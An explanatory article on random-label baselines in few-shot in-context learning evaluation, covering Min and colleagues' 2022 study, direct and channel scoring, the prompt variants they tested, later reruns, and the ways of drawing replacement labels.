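# Random-label baselines in in-context learning evaluation: what they control for and how they can mislead

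## Few-shot prompts and the random-label control

A language model is a program that takes text and assigns a probability to every token (a word or a piece of a word) that might come next. Pretraining on a very large body of text sets its weights, the numbers that determine those probabilities. In-context learning means getting the model to perform a task by putting examples of the task in its prompt, the text it has to continue, without changing the weights. *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020), which introduced OpenAI's 175-billion-weight model GPT-3, established most of the vocabulary. An example in the prompt is called a demonstration. A few-shot prompt contains several demonstrations, a one-shot prompt contains one, and a zero-shot prompt contains none.

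Researchers use the random-label control to check whether a model that does well on a few-shot prompt learned the task from the demonstrations. They keep the example inputs, replace the correct answers with randomly drawn ones, and measure how far the score falls.

### A sentiment prompt with four demonstrations

Zhao, Wallace and colleagues (2021), in *Calibrate Before Use*, illustrate few-shot prompting with two tiny film reviews and a third one for the model to classify. With two more reviews in the same style, the prompt looks like this:

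```
Input: Subpar acting. Sentiment: Negative
Input: Beautiful film. Sentiment: Positive
Input: The plot goes nowhere. Sentiment: Negative
Input: I would happily watch it again. Sentiment: Positive
Input: Amazing. Sentiment:
```

The first four lines are demonstrations, each pairing an input (the review) with a label. The last line is the query, an input whose label the model has to supply. In a real evaluation, the reviews come from a dataset that records the correct answer for each one, called the gold label. All four demonstrations above have their gold labels. The researcher keeps the query's gold label, Positive, out of the prompt and uses it to mark the model's answer.

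The label space is the set of possible labels, here just two. A label name is the word or symbol that stands for a class in the prompt. The class of favourable reviews is the same whether the prompt calls it "great", "A" or "1". In *Noisy Channel Language Model Prompting for Few-Shot Text Classification*, Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021) call the function from classes to words a verbalizer. The two names in their film-review example are whole sentences, "It was great" and "It was terrible". For two-way tasks, Brown and colleagues used meaningful names such as "True" and "False" rather than 0 and 1.

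Everything else in the prompt, namely the words "Input:" and "Sentiment:", the spaces and the line breaks, belongs to the template. *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* (Min, Lyu and colleagues, 2022), which made the random-label control famous, mostly used minimal templates, in which the label follows the input with no added words. Its GPT-3 prompts had one line break between an input and its label and three between demonstrations. The paper also tried wordier templates from earlier work, with phrases such as "The answer is:" before the label.

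In multiple-choice tasks, the label space changes from question to question. One item in the 2022 paper is "What creates a valley?", with the options feet, rock, water and sand. The paper calls these options labels too, though they are hardly labels in the ordinary sense, and the random-label control applies to them in the same way.

The demonstrations usually come from the dataset's training portion and the queries from a separate one. For each query, Brown and colleagues drew K training examples at random, typically between 10 and 100, because that was how many fit in the 2,048 tokens GPT-3 could process at once. Every test input serves as a query, and accuracy is the share of queries on which the model's prediction matches the gold label.

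### How a prediction is read off

The model's raw output after "Sentiment:" is a probability for every token in its vocabulary, so the researcher needs a rule for turning that output into an answer. Write the demonstrations as (x₁, y₁), …, (xₖ, yₖ), where each x is an input and each y its label. Write x for the query's input and C for the label space. The predicted label ŷ is then

ŷ = argmax over y in C of P(y | x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ, x)

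"Argmax" means the member of C with the highest probability. Suppose that after the final "Sentiment:" the model assigns a probability of 0.35 to "Good", 0.30 to "Positive" and 0.12 to "Negative". The prediction is "Positive" because "Good" is not in C. The prediction would also be "Positive" if "Positive" had a probability of 0.03 and "Negative" 0.02, so accuracy would be the same in both cases.

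If a label name is longer than one token, its probability is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each conditional on the ones before it. Longer names therefore tend to have lower probabilities. To correct for this, Brown and colleagues compared likelihoods per token for most multiple-choice tasks.

This way of scoring, the probability of the label given the input, is direct scoring. Channel scoring runs the other way and takes the probability of the input given the label. In the sentiment example each line would start with its label, as in "Sentiment: Positive Input: Amazing.", and the four demonstrations would have the same reversed order. The researcher computes how probable the text "Amazing." is after the label Positive, then how probable it is after the label Negative, and picks the label that makes the review more likely. Bayes' rule justifies the reversal:

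P(y | x) = P(x | y) · P(y) / P(x)

P(x) is the same for every label, so it does not affect the ranking. If we also assume that all labels are equally common beforehand, P(y) does not affect it either, and ranking labels by P(x | y) gives the same order as ranking them by P(y | x). This holds exactly when both probabilities come from a single consistent distribution. A language model's estimates in the two directions may not be consistent with each other, and in practice the two methods can disagree. The 2021 paper used the channel method because it requires the model to account for every word of the input, whereas a direct model has to produce only the label.

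*A Survey on In-context Learning* (Dong, Li and colleagues, 2023) lists a third option, which scores the whole sequence of demonstrations, query and candidate label by its perplexity (a measure of how improbable the model finds a text). Only direct and channel scoring matter for the history of the random-label control. The "12 models" of the 2022 paper are six language models, each run once with each of these two methods.

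### Taking away the demonstrations, or only their labels

The zero-shot version of the prompt drops the four demonstrations:

```
Input: Amazing. Sentiment:
```

The prediction becomes the argmax over y in C of P(y | x). The prompt doesn't specify that the answer should be "Positive" or "Negative" rather than "great" or "5/5", but the researcher still compares the same two label names. The term "zero-shot" can also refer to a prompt with a plain-language instruction, as it does in Brown and colleagues' definition. The no-demonstration condition in *Rethinking the Role of Demonstrations* uses only the test input.

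For the random-label version, the researcher goes back to the four-demonstration prompt and draws each label afresh from C, with equal chances. With two labels that amounts to a coin flip per line. Say the coin gives Positive, Positive, Negative, Negative:

```
Input: Subpar acting. Sentiment: Positive
Input: Beautiful film. Sentiment: Positive
Input: The plot goes nowhere. Sentiment: Negative
Input: I would happily watch it again. Sentiment: Negative
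Input: Amazing. Sentiment:
```

The second and third reviews have kept their gold labels by luck, and the first and fourth now carry wrong ones. If ỹᵢ stands for the label drawn for the i-th input, the prediction is

ŷ = argmax over y in C of P(y | x₁, ỹ₁, …, xₖ, ỹₖ, x)

The random-label control changes only the demonstrations. The researcher still marks the answer against the query's gold label, so "Positive" for "Amazing." counts as correct and "Negative" as wrong, as with the original prompt. "Performance with random labels" therefore means how often the model classifies new reviews correctly when the labels in its prompt are no guide to the right answer. It does not measure how well the model reproduces the random labels, which come from coin flips and so follow no rule.

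The comparison is an ablation, in which the experimenter removes or corrupts one component of a system, holds everything else fixed, and attributes any change in the score to that component. The gold-label and random-label prompts have the same reviews in the same order, and the same template, allowed labels and query. They differ in the input-label mapping, the rule that pairs each input with its label. The gold-random gap is the score with gold labels minus the score with random labels, and it estimates how much a correct mapping in the prompt improves the score.

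Comparing the few-shot prompt with the zero-shot prompt cannot isolate the effect of the mapping from reviews to labels, because removing the demonstrations also removes the example reviews, the label names and the repeated layout. A fall in accuracy could come from losing any of the four.

Kossen, Gal and Rainforth (2023), in *In-Context Learning Learns Label Relationships but Is Not Conventional Learning*, express the idea as a null hypothesis that the model's predictions do not depend on how labels are paired with inputs in the prompt. If that were true, randomising the labels should not change any measure of the predictions, including the underlying probabilities. *When Demonstrations Fail* (2026) applies the same logic to models that process audio. It pairs each clip with another clip's label, which breaks the audio-to-label mapping but preserves the label space and the output format.

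### Three things called "random"

Papers on in-context learning use "random baseline" for three quite different things, and a reader who mixes them up will misread the tables.

*Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation* (Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues, 2026) includes a baseline called "random few-shot", in which the model judges whether a statement is true after seeing demonstrations with randomly assigned binary labels. Each statement's score is the log probability of a positive token such as "Yes" minus that of a negative token such as "No". The paper also uses zero-shot prompts as a second baseline and prompts with gold labels as a ceiling. Only the labels in the prompt are random, and predictions are graded against the true answers in every condition. Some studies instead shuffle the existing answers among the demonstrations, as *Understanding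 In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers* (2025) does in its "random" condition.

Choosing demonstrations at random is different from randomizing their labels, because the chosen demonstrations keep their correct labels. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Selecting Demonstrations for Many-Shot In-Context Learning via Gradient Matching*, compare their selection method with a baseline called "Random", which picks demonstrations from the training set at random. *Learning to Select Visual In-Context Demonstrations* (2026) has a similar "Random" baseline for tasks with images. These comparisons measure the value of careful selection, not the value of correct labels. The demonstrations in Brown and colleagues' ordinary few-shot prompts were also "random" in this sense, and all had gold labels.

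A random classifier guesses labels without using a prompt or a model. If it guesses among m labels with equal probability, its expected accuracy is 1/m, or 50% for the sentiment prompt. *Stronger Random Baselines for In-Context Learning* (Yauney and Mimno, 2024) treats 1/m as the standard random baseline.

One paper can contain more than one of these. *What In-Context Learning "Learns" In-Context* (Pan, Gao and colleagues, 2023) has a setting called RANDOM, with random labels in the prompt, and compares it with a "random baseline" that guesses. Kossen and colleagues have all three: they randomise labels, average over randomly drawn sets of demonstrations, and compare against a guesser, though their guesser predicts each class with a probability equal to its frequency in the data.

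A language model prompted with random labels can still score above chance. Statisticians have long used permutation tests, which retrain a classifier on shuffled labels to check whether inputs and labels are associated at all. That classifier learns only from the shuffled labels, so it should do about as well as guessing on new cases. But a language model can also use what it learned in pretraining, so its score with random labels has no fixed expected value. The score can fall anywhere from chance to the gold-label score, depending on what the model has already learned and how the labels in the prompt affect its predictions.

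### Learning from the prompt, or knowing already

A good few-shot score on film reviews has two possible explanations, and under both the model would label "Amazing." as Positive. The model may have learned from the demonstrations that praise goes with "Positive", or it may have learned that association from web reviews during pretraining and needed the demonstrations only as a hint about what sort of answer to give.

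Brown and colleagues recognized the ambiguity and left it open, defining their terms so as not to prejudge it. In their discussion of limitations, they suggested that GPT-3 might fall at different points, depending on the task, on a spectrum between using what it learned in pretraining and learning on the spot. They argued that the ability to translate must come from pretraining, whereas defining nonsense words seemed closer to learning on the spot.

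*A Circuit for In-Context Learning* (2026) includes an extreme case of the second kind, a set of prompts made of invented words. Words ending in -om go with quil and words ending in -ak go with zorp, as in "kludom trolom blidom -> quil" and "tratak grodak gridak -> zorp". No model can have memorised that pairing in pretraining. If the labels were random, the model would have no basis for an answer, and accuracy should drop to chance. Film reviews are near the opposite extreme. Min and colleagues reported in 2022 that random labels reduced the accuracy of the models of the day surprisingly little on standard benchmarks. The natural interpretation was that those benchmarks mostly measured prior knowledge, though later experiments have complicated it.

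The answer matters to anyone who wants a model to follow a rule it does not already know. A company that sorts complaints into its own categories needs the labels in the prompt to affect the model's output, and a high score on film reviews is weak evidence that they will. Kossen and colleagues make a similar point about safety, arguing that proposals to align a model through examples in its prompt work only if those examples can change its behaviour enough.

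Other researchers have the opposite interest and want to draw out knowledge already in a model, on questions where nobody has reliable answers to put in the demonstrations. A random-label prompt is an easy starting point because they can write one without knowing which answers are right. The Alignment Forum post *eliciting base models with simple unsupervised techniques* uses it as a baseline for this purpose.

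## What random labels remove from a prompt and what they leave

Random labels break the link between the film reviews and their correct labels, but leave the reviews, the two label names and the layout in place. Min and colleagues (2022) also removed these other features, in several combinations, to find out where the benefit of demonstrations comes from.

### Four properties of a demonstration

They distinguished four properties. One is the input-label mapping, which random labels break. The distribution of inputs is the kind of text the inputs are, in this case short English film reviews like the query. The label space, as the prompt presents it, consists of the labels that appear in the demonstrations. The format is the pattern of an input followed by a label, repeated down the prompt. Applied to film reviews, their six prompt variants look like this:

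| Prompt variant | One demonstration | Mapping | Input distribution | Label space | Format |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gold labels | Subpar acting. / Negative | kept | kept | kept | kept |
| Random labels | Subpar acting. / Positive | broken | kept | kept | kept |
| Unrelated inputs, random labels | The bridge reopens in May. / Positive | broken | broken | kept | kept |
| Random English words as labels | Subpar acting. / lantern | broken | kept | broken | kept |
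| Inputs only | Subpar acting. | broken | kept | broken | broken |
| Labels only | Positive | broken | broken | kept | broken |

The last four variants, like the random-label prompt, lack a correct mapping, so the gold-label prompt is the wrong baseline for them. Min and colleagues measured the effect of the label space by comparing random labels with random English words, since both prompts have real inputs, the same layout and no usable mapping. They measured the effect of the format by comparing bare inputs with the same inputs followed by random English words.

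No variant in the study keeps a correct mapping from inputs to labels while changing something else. The study therefore shows what the inputs, label names and format contribute only when the labels are uninformative, and they might contribute more or less alongside correct labels. This is hard to test with unrelated inputs, because a sentence about a bridge has no correct label in a film-review task. The label space is easy to test, and later researchers did so by consistently replacing the label names with meaningless symbols.

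### The main experiment

Min and colleagues tested six language models, all now old: GPT-2 Large (774 million weights), MetaICL (GPT-2 Large with further training), GPT-J (6 billion), two fairseq models (6.7 and 13 billion) and GPT-3 (175 billion). The paper counts twelve models because it uses a direct and a channel version of each. These twelve are not fully independent, since the two versions share weights and MetaICL was trained from GPT-2 Large.

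The 26 datasets comprised 16 classification tasks and 10 multiple-choice tasks, covering sentiment, paraphrase, hate speech, question answering, sentence completion and natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). Each prompt had 16 demonstrations drawn uniformly from the training data, and the researchers repeated every run with five random seeds, each giving a different set of demonstrations. Because of limited resources, they tested fairseq 13B and GPT-3 on only six datasets with three seeds, so there is less evidence for the largest models than for the others.

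They measured performance on multiple-choice tasks by accuracy and on classification tasks by macro-F1. The F1 score of a class is the harmonic mean of precision (the share of the model's predictions of that class that are correct) and recall (the share of the class's examples that the model labels correctly). Macro-F1 averages the F1 scores of all the classes, so a model can't score well by always predicting the most common label.

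Demonstrations with gold labels clearly improved on the zero-shot prompt for most models. Replacing the gold labels with random ones removed little of that improvement. Nearly every model dropped by 0 to 5 points, and the average drop was 2.6 points in classification and 1.7 in multiple choice.

The number of demonstrations made little difference to the gap between gold and random labels. Min and colleagues varied it for channel MetaICL on classification and direct GPT-J on multiple choice, the best performers with fewer than 13 billion parameters. The gap stayed between 0.8 and 1.6 points, except for 4.4 points in classification with only four demonstrations, which they attributed to high variance. Scores rose little beyond eight demonstrations with either kind of label. This suggests that the models weren't learning the mapping from the examples, because a model that was ought to benefit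 from more of them.

### Changing the inputs, the label names and the layout

To test the other properties, Min and colleagues used MetaICL and GPT-J on nine of the datasets. They first replaced the demonstration inputs with sentences from a news corpus, matched in length to the test input, and kept the random labels. Channel MetaICL and both versions of GPT-J scored 3 to 16 points lower than with random labels on real inputs. On multiple choice, direct GPT-J did worse than with no demonstrations. Only direct MetaICL's performance hardly changed. So for most of these models, having the right kind of text in the demonstrations mattered more than having the right labels. The researchers suggested that familiar text makes the task more like ordinary language modelling, in which a model continues a passage with similar text.

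The next experiment restored the real inputs and used random English words as labels, with as many different words as the task had labels. One financial-news example was labeled "unanimity" and another "wave". Scores fell by 5 to 16 points with direct scoring but by only 0 to 2 with channel scoring, where some scores rose. This is consistent with how the two methods work, since seeing the candidate labels helps a direct model, which has to produce one, but matters less to a channel model, which is given the label.

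*In-Context Fixation* (Liu, 2026) shows how strongly the labels in a prompt can restrict a direct model's output. Its prompts paired descriptions of animals ("barks, fetches sticks") with nonsense labels from a set of five. Across four base models, those five words received 42 to 67% of the next-token probability, while the correct answer "dog" received less than 0.2%. Min and colleagues' scoring misses most of this shift because it only compares the original label names with each other. The 5 to 16 points they report therefore measure only how much worse the models got at ranking those names.

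The multiple-choice results are more surprising. The options change with every question, so the demonstrations can't show a fixed label space, yet direct models still did worse when random words replaced the options. Min and colleagues guessed that the options within a dataset are similar in kind, such as the everyday objects ("Bolts", "Screws") in a set of elementary science questions, and that the models picked up on this similarity.

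Prompts that listed only the inputs or only the labels did about as well as no demonstrations, or worse. Restoring the input-label format recovered most of the gain from gold-label demonstrations, even when random text replaced the inputs or the labels. Direct MetaICL, given random news sentences paired with random labels, kept 95% of that gain in classification and 82% in multiple choice. With channel scoring, real inputs paired with random English words preserved 82% of the gain for MetaICL and 87% for GPT-J in classification, and 86% and 75% in multiple choice. The random text carries no information about the task and only maintains the pattern of input and label, which the models apparently needed to treat the query as the next item to complete.

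A change meant for one property of a prompt can easily spoil another. In one variant, Min and colleagues replaced every demonstration input with the test input and gave each copy a random label. This should have fully met the requirement for inputs from the right distribution, but it did much worse than most other prompts with demonstrations. They suspected that the model treated the sixteen copies of one sentence as a separator between labels rather than as examples.

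Later work with different methods supports the emphasis on labels and format. In *Does In-Context Learning Really Learn?*, Long, Wu and colleagues (2024) split the benefit of demonstrations into three parts: getting the model to answer within the label space, getting it to use the right format, and improving its ability to tell the classes apart (discrimination). On four general-purpose models, they found large effects on label space and format but only a marginal effect on discrimination.

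*When Demonstrations Fail* tests something similar inside two audio models by blocking attention, the mechanism through which a model draws on earlier parts of its prompt. Blocking attention to the demonstration labels reduced accuracy on recognising a speaker's emotion or gender to nearly zero. Accuracy usually stayed well above zero when attention to the demonstration audio was blocked instead, although one model's gender recognition collapsed in that case too. Blind guessing between two valid answers would be right about half the time, so the models had probably stopped giving valid answers, as one would expect if the labels mainly served to define the label space.

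### MetaICL, the model that reacted least

MetaICL reacted least of all to random labels, losing only 0.1 to 0.9 points, and the reason lies in its training. Min, Lewis and colleagues (2021), in *MetaICL*, built it to be good at learning from prompts. At each training step they picked one task from a large collection, drew k + 1 examples of it and joined them into one sequence. They then adjusted the weights to raise

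P(yₖ₊₁ | x₁, y₁, …, xₖ, yₖ, xₖ₊₁)

which is the probability of the last example's label given the k examples before it. This is the few-shot prompt turned into a training exercise. In the channel version, the labels come first and the model learns to produce the last input. The collection contained 142 datasets, and the evaluation tasks never overlapped with the training tasks.

When the team trained on datasets with many examples and tested on datasets with few, the method raised the average score with direct scoring from 38.2 for plain GPT-2 Large to 43.3. With channel scoring, the average rose from 43.1 to 49.1, slightly above the 48.6 of GPT-J, a model nearly eight times as large. The MetaICL paper explained the improvement by saying that the model "learns to recover the semantics of the task from the given examples".

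The random-label results a year later make that description doubtful, at least if "semantics" includes the mapping from inputs to labels. A model that inferred this mapping from the examples should perform worse when the examples contradict it. Min and colleagues concluded in 2022 that the training had taught the model to ignore the mapping and rely on simpler features of the prompt, such as layout and label names, which they thought were easier to exploit.

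MetaICL's training may also explain its insensitivity to the mapping between inputs and labels. The label words in its training data came from the original datasets and usually had a meaning. A model that recognised a sentiment task from such words could often predict the last label without using the earlier input-label pairings, so training did little to make it use them. If so, the insensitivity comes from MetaICL's training data as much as from in-context learning, and it is weak evidence about models without this training.

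### Datasets and models that do not fit the average

The averages hide some large gaps. On financial_phrasebank, a set of financial news sentences classified as positive, negative or neutral, GPT-J lost nearly 14 points with random labels. Several hate-speech datasets also had sizeable gaps. A 14-point loss on one of 16 classification tasks raises the average loss by less than a point.

Min and colleagues did not determine the cause. These tasks may depend on conventions that a model can't guess from the label names, whereas labeling "Amazing." requires hardly any convention. For example, one of the financial sentences reports that a company did not disclose a purchase price. It is labeled neutral, but "negative" would not be absurd. Hate speech labels similarly depend on the instructions the annotators had. Correctly labeled demonstrations can convey such conventions, unlike randomly labeled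 ones.

With direct scoring, GPT-2 Large, GPT-J and fairseq 6.7B did not do significantly better than guessing on many of the classification datasets. Scrambling the labels can't lower the score much when a model is already guessing, so a small gap there is uninformative. In the MetaICL paper, 16 demonstrations with gold labels raised GPT-2 Large's score over the classification tasks from 34.2 to 37.4 with direct scoring and from 37.3 to 46.3 with channel scoring. A drop of 2.6 points would erase most of the first gain but less than a third of the second. Channel fairseq 13B scored significantly better with no demonstrations than with gold-label ones. Min and colleagues acknowledged these cases in a footnote and gave the models concerned less weight in the rest of their analysis.

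### Reruns on newer models

Most 2025 and 2026 reruns of the 2022 study find larger effects from random labels than the original did. The closest rerun, in *Understanding In-Context Learning Beyond Transformers*, uses the same 16 classification datasets, with 4 to 32 demonstrations. It tests seven models with around a billion weights each. Three are ordinary transformers (Gemma 3, Llama 3.2 and Qwen2.5), and the other four replace some or all of their attention with a running summary of the text. Scores varied markedly with the share of correct labels, which the researchers noted contradicts the 2022 finding.

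Size can't explain the disagreement, since these models are about as small as GPT-2 Large and much smaller than GPT-J. Newer training data may explain it, and so may the scoring, because the rerun compared only the first token of each answer and did not use the channel method. Two of the seven models gained almost nothing from gold labels, so the rerun also includes models with little gain for random labels to remove.

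Within one family of models, size seems to affect how much shuffled labels hurt performance. *In-Context Learning Can Help Vision-Language Models Overcome Training Priors* (2026) tests Qwen3-VL, a vision-language model, on 32 demonstrations with shuffled labels. On a simple set of tasks, the 235-billion-parameter version fell from 81.1% with no demonstrations to 57.5%, while the 2-billion-parameter version went from 63.7% to 63.4%. The large model's drop of almost 24 points would be hard to explain if it had ignored how images were paired with answers, because the demonstrations still had suitable images and valid answers.

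Liu describes the 2026 experiments as replicating the random-label result, but the results support this only in part. In a test with four possible answers (dog, cat, bird and fish), three models scored 78 to 92% with correct, balanced labels and 45 to 73% with random ones. Llama-3.2-1B lost only 5 points, but Pythia-1B lost 32. Eight demonstrations with the same wrong label brought all three models down to 0%, which random labels did not do. The test was small, with 20 items and ten random seeds per condition, but Pythia-1B's loss is still far outside the range Min and colleagues reported for whole models.

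The audio experiments come closest to confirming the original finding, but they also show its limits. In *When Demonstrations Fail*, shuffling the labels didn't change how well the models followed the output format, and performance on emotion recognition, which has four categories, stayed about the same. Gender recognition got worse in one of the two models when the prompt had many demonstrations. Speech transcription got noticeably worse in both. Transcription has no short list of possible answers, so a mismatched transcript gives the model little information beyond the layout and misrepresents the task.

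Demonstrations can also matter more when the researcher chooses them for each query. In *Definitions, Label Names, or Demonstrations?*, Mishra, Gupta and colleagues (2026) had models classify political texts, using the training examples most similar to each text as demonstrations. In one condition they changed the demonstrations' labels by a consistent rule but kept the texts and written category definitions the same. On reports of political violence in Pakistan, the score against the original labels fell from 77.4 to 45.5 for Mistral-7B and from 80.6 to 43.0 for Llama-3.3-70B. On news reports of protests, Llama-3.3-70B fell only from 63.9 to 56.6.

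These labels were consistently wrong rather than random, so the figures are not directly comparable with a gap between gold and random labels. But they show how much performance can depend on the labels when the demonstrations resemble the query. Mishra and colleagues also tried using the most common label among the retrieved examples as the answer, without a language model. On the violence reports, this achieved about 90% of Mistral's gain from retrieval. When demonstrations are this similar to the query, their labels nearly reveal the answer. Min and colleagues drew their demonstrations at random from the training set, where the label on a review about acting, for example, is little help in classifying another review.

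None of these studies repeats the full 2022 design, with both scoring methods and all 26 datasets, on a large current model. They still show that the small average drop is not a general property of in-context learning.

### From nearly equal scores to "the model ignores the labels"

The 2022 result, often cited as proof that language models ignore the labels in their prompts, supports that conclusion only if five premises hold. Later critics have disputed different premises.

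1. Random labels break the mapping and leave everything else as it was. This is only roughly true. Some labels stay correct by luck, and equal-chance draws can change how common each label is. They can also shrink the label space. If a prompt has eight demonstrations and four equally likely labels, a given label is missing with probability (3/4)⁸, or about 10%. In Liu's four-way test, leaving "dog" out of the demonstrations cut accuracy to between 1 and 46%. With the 16 demonstrations and two or three labels of many tasks in the 2022 study, a missing label would have been rare.

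2. Gold-label demonstrations improve the score in the first place. The near-guessing models and fairseq 13B are counterexamples from the 2022 study itself. More recent models often do have a gain to lose. *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* (2025) reports that eight correct demonstrations raised Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct from 69.5 to 79.3% on average over eight classification tasks.

3. Random labels score almost as well as gold ones. Min and colleagues measured this directly, and as an average over their datasets and models it stands. The objections concern individual datasets, such as financial_phrasebank, and the newer models in the reruns.

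4. A model that used the mapping would score much lower without it. Kossen and colleagues reject this step. They found that predictions almost always depend on the labels in the prompt, and a change in the model's probabilities need not change which label comes out on top. There is a simpler worry too. A model might follow the labels when they form a consistent pattern and fall back on what it already knows when they don't. Its score with random labels would then be high even though it can learn a mapping. Consistent relabelling, as in the political-text experiments, tests for that and random labels do not.

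5. The models and tasks in the experiment are typical. Pan and colleagues attack this premise with respect to models. They separated recognising a familiar task from learning a new mapping, and found that the second ability appears as models grow and improves with more demonstrations. *Understanding the Dynamics of Demonstration Conflict in In-Context Learning* (2026) attacks it with respect to tasks. Where a model has to infer the rule from the prompt, corrupting a single demonstration already lowers accuracy substantially, even though the remaining ones still support the right rule.

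If true, the first four premises would show that certain models made little use of the mapping on certain benchmarks. Only the fifth extends this to language models in general. The fourth looks like the weakest, because more data on random-label accuracy alone could not distinguish a model that never uses labels from one that uses them only when they make sense.

Min and colleagues write in their introduction that the result strongly suggests the model "does not rely on the input-label mapping", but a few paragraphs later they write that it does not rely on it "as much as we thought". The weaker claim fits their data better.

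They also distinguished two senses of "learning". In the strict sense, learning means "capturing the input-label correspondence given in the training data", and they thought their findings suggest that language models do not learn new tasks from a prompt in this way. In the broad sense, it can also mean "adapting to specific input and label distributions" and to the layout of the examples. The models did learn in this broad sense, since the demonstrations made their predictions more accurate. Much of the later dispute is about the strict sense, and Long and colleagues' results are consistent with the broad one.

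Their claim is narrower than its reputation suggests. They tested only classification and multiple choice, leaving out free-form generation because it is hard to scramble the answers there without also changing what they look like. They also said that models might rely more on correct labels in artificial tasks. In a reply to reviewers, they wrote that they expected the findings to hold only where the model had already learned something in pretraining about how inputs and labels correspond. They considered in-context learning risky for problems outside the pretraining data, and suggested that practitioners might prefer to collect labelled examples and train the model on them.

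## How random labels are drawn, and how many stay correct

In the film-review prompt with random labels, two of the four labels stayed correct after the coin flips. Another set of four flips could have left all of them correct, or none, or made every label "Positive". The rule for drawing labels determines how many stay correct on average and how often each label appears in the prompt. Both can change the score, so the gap between scores with gold labels and scores with random labels is hard to interpret without knowing the rule.

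### Six ways to replace the labels

Suppose a task has m labels, a prompt has k demonstrations, and class c makes up a share p_c of the dataset.

Uniform draws give every label the same chance, however common its class is. Min and colleagues used them in their main experiment. Frequency-matched draws give each label a probability equal to its share of the training data. If class c has share p_c, an input belongs to that class with probability p_c and gets its label with probability p_c, so the expected share of correct labels is the sum of p_c² over the classes.

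Shuffling randomly reassigns the prompt's own gold labels among its demonstrations. If n_c of the k demonstrations belong to class c, the expected share of correct labels is the sum of (n_c/k)² over all classes. Forced balance uses every label equally often and assigns the labels to demonstrations at random. Always-wrong labeling replaces each gold label with a different one. Constant labeling gives every demonstration the same label, which is correct for the share of demonstrations that belong to that class.

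The table compares the schemes for two classes. The shuffling figures assume 16 demonstrations picked at random from the dataset.

| Scheme | Expected share correct | Correct if classes are 50/50 | Correct if classes are 90/10 | Label frequencies in the 90/10 case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform draws | 1/m | 50% | 50% | 50/50 on average |
| Frequency-matched draws | sum of p_c² | 50% | 82% | 90/10 on average |
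| Shuffling within the prompt | sum of (n_c/k)² | 53% | 83% | same as with gold labels |
| Forced balance | 1/m | 50% | 50% | exactly 50/50 |
| Always wrong | 0 | 0% | 0% | 10/90 on average |
| One constant label | p_c of that label | 50% | 90% or 10% | all one label |

Individual prompts can be far from these averages. With two classes and 16 demonstrations, uniform draws leave 8 labels correct on average, but about 10% of draws leave 11 or more correct and another 10% leave 5 or fewer. With four demonstrations, one draw in sixteen reproduces the gold labels exactly, and one in eight gives every demonstration the same label. Forcing the labels to be balanced fixes how often each label appears, but the number of correct labels still varies. For eight positive and eight negative reviews, that number has a standard deviation of about 2.1, compared with 2.0 for uniform draws.

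With more classes, uniform draws often leave a label out. *OLMES* (2024), a standard for evaluating language models, uses prompts with five hand-picked demonstrations whose correct answers cover the label space evenly. If a researcher replaced those answers with uniform draws from A, B, C and D, at least one letter would be missing from 77% of the prompts.

Labels can be mostly correct and still uninformative. When labels are drawn to match the class frequencies of a 90/10 dataset, every input has a 90% chance of getting the common label, whatever its class. The mapping can't be learned from these labels alone, although 82% of them are correct. But a language model also has knowledge from pretraining, and the labels of about 13 of the 16 demonstrations would agree with it. With two classes, labels that are always wrong reveal the whole mapping in reverse, even though none of them is correct.

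### When label frequencies change along with the mapping

*BiasICL* (2025) shows that the mix of labels in the demonstrations can affect predictions. It tested vision-language models on detecting malignant skin lesions and collapsed lungs in medical images. With the number of demonstrations held constant, the models gave positive answers more often as the share of positive labels rose, and the relationship was mostly close to linear.

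Reif and Schwartz (2024), in *Beyond Performance*, found a smaller effect on performance. They tested 7- and 13-billion-parameter models on 197 two-class tasks with eight demonstrations, varying the balance from four of each label to eight of one. On average, performance and label bias barely changed until one label had a single demonstration or none. The two findings are compatible because a model's answers can shift towards one label without much changing its average performance across many tasks.

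When labels are drawn uniformly for eight demonstrations, one of the two labels appears at most once in about 7% of prompts. With sixteen demonstrations, this happens in fewer than one prompt in a thousand. It is far more common with gold labels from a dataset split 90/10, occurring in 81% of prompts with eight demonstrations. On such a dataset, replacing gold labels with uniform ones usually makes the prompt much more balanced, so the comparison changes label balance as well as label correctness.

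Min and colleagues checked whether this affected their result by repeating the classification experiment with frequency-matched draws. The gap between gold and random labels fell from 1.9 to 1.3 points for channel MetaICL and from 5.0 to 3.5 points for channel GPT-J. They presented this as further evidence that the mapping between inputs and labels matters little.

Frequency matching also makes more labels correct, so the gap may have shrunk either because the label frequencies no longer changed or because the prompts contained fewer wrong labels. On a 90/10 dataset, no experiment can fully separate these explanations while keeping the original frequencies. In a prompt with 18 common-class and 2 rare-class demonstrations, swapping labels without changing their totals can make at most four of them wrong, so at least 80% stay correct. A researcher who wants half the labels to be wrong without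 changing the frequencies has to start from balanced demonstrations.

### Partly correct and always-wrong labels

Another approach is to set the number of correct labels directly. For a prompt with a% correct labels, Min and colleagues randomly chose k × a/100 of the k demonstrations to keep their gold labels and gave each of the others a randomly chosen wrong one. With two classes, the 50% setting fixes the number of correct labels at the average for a uniform draw, so the labels give no evidence for the right mapping. With four classes, a uniform draw leaves only 25% correct on average, so a prompt with 50% correct labels still favours the right mapping.

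When every label was wrong, the models kept most of the benefit of demonstrations. MetaICL kept 92% of its gain over the zero-shot prompt in classification and all of it in multiple choice, and GPT-J kept 97% in multiple choice. GPT-J's classification score fell by nearly 10% but stayed significantly above the zero-shot score.

The result with always-wrong labels seems to be stronger evidence than the random-label result, because a model that followed such labels on a two-class task would get almost everything wrong. But the classification test covered only five datasets and used channel scoring. It left out financial_phrasebank, where random labels hurt performance most. Three of the five datasets have two classes, so their labels were fully inverted. The other two have three classes, so a random wrong label rules out only one answer.

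With three or more classes, researchers can also replace each class's label with a fixed wrong one. For natural language inference, *Semantic Anchors in In-Context Learning* replaces entailment with neutral, neutral with contradiction, and contradiction with entailment. Unlike Min and colleagues' random wrong labels, these labels teach a single rule that contradicts the correct one.

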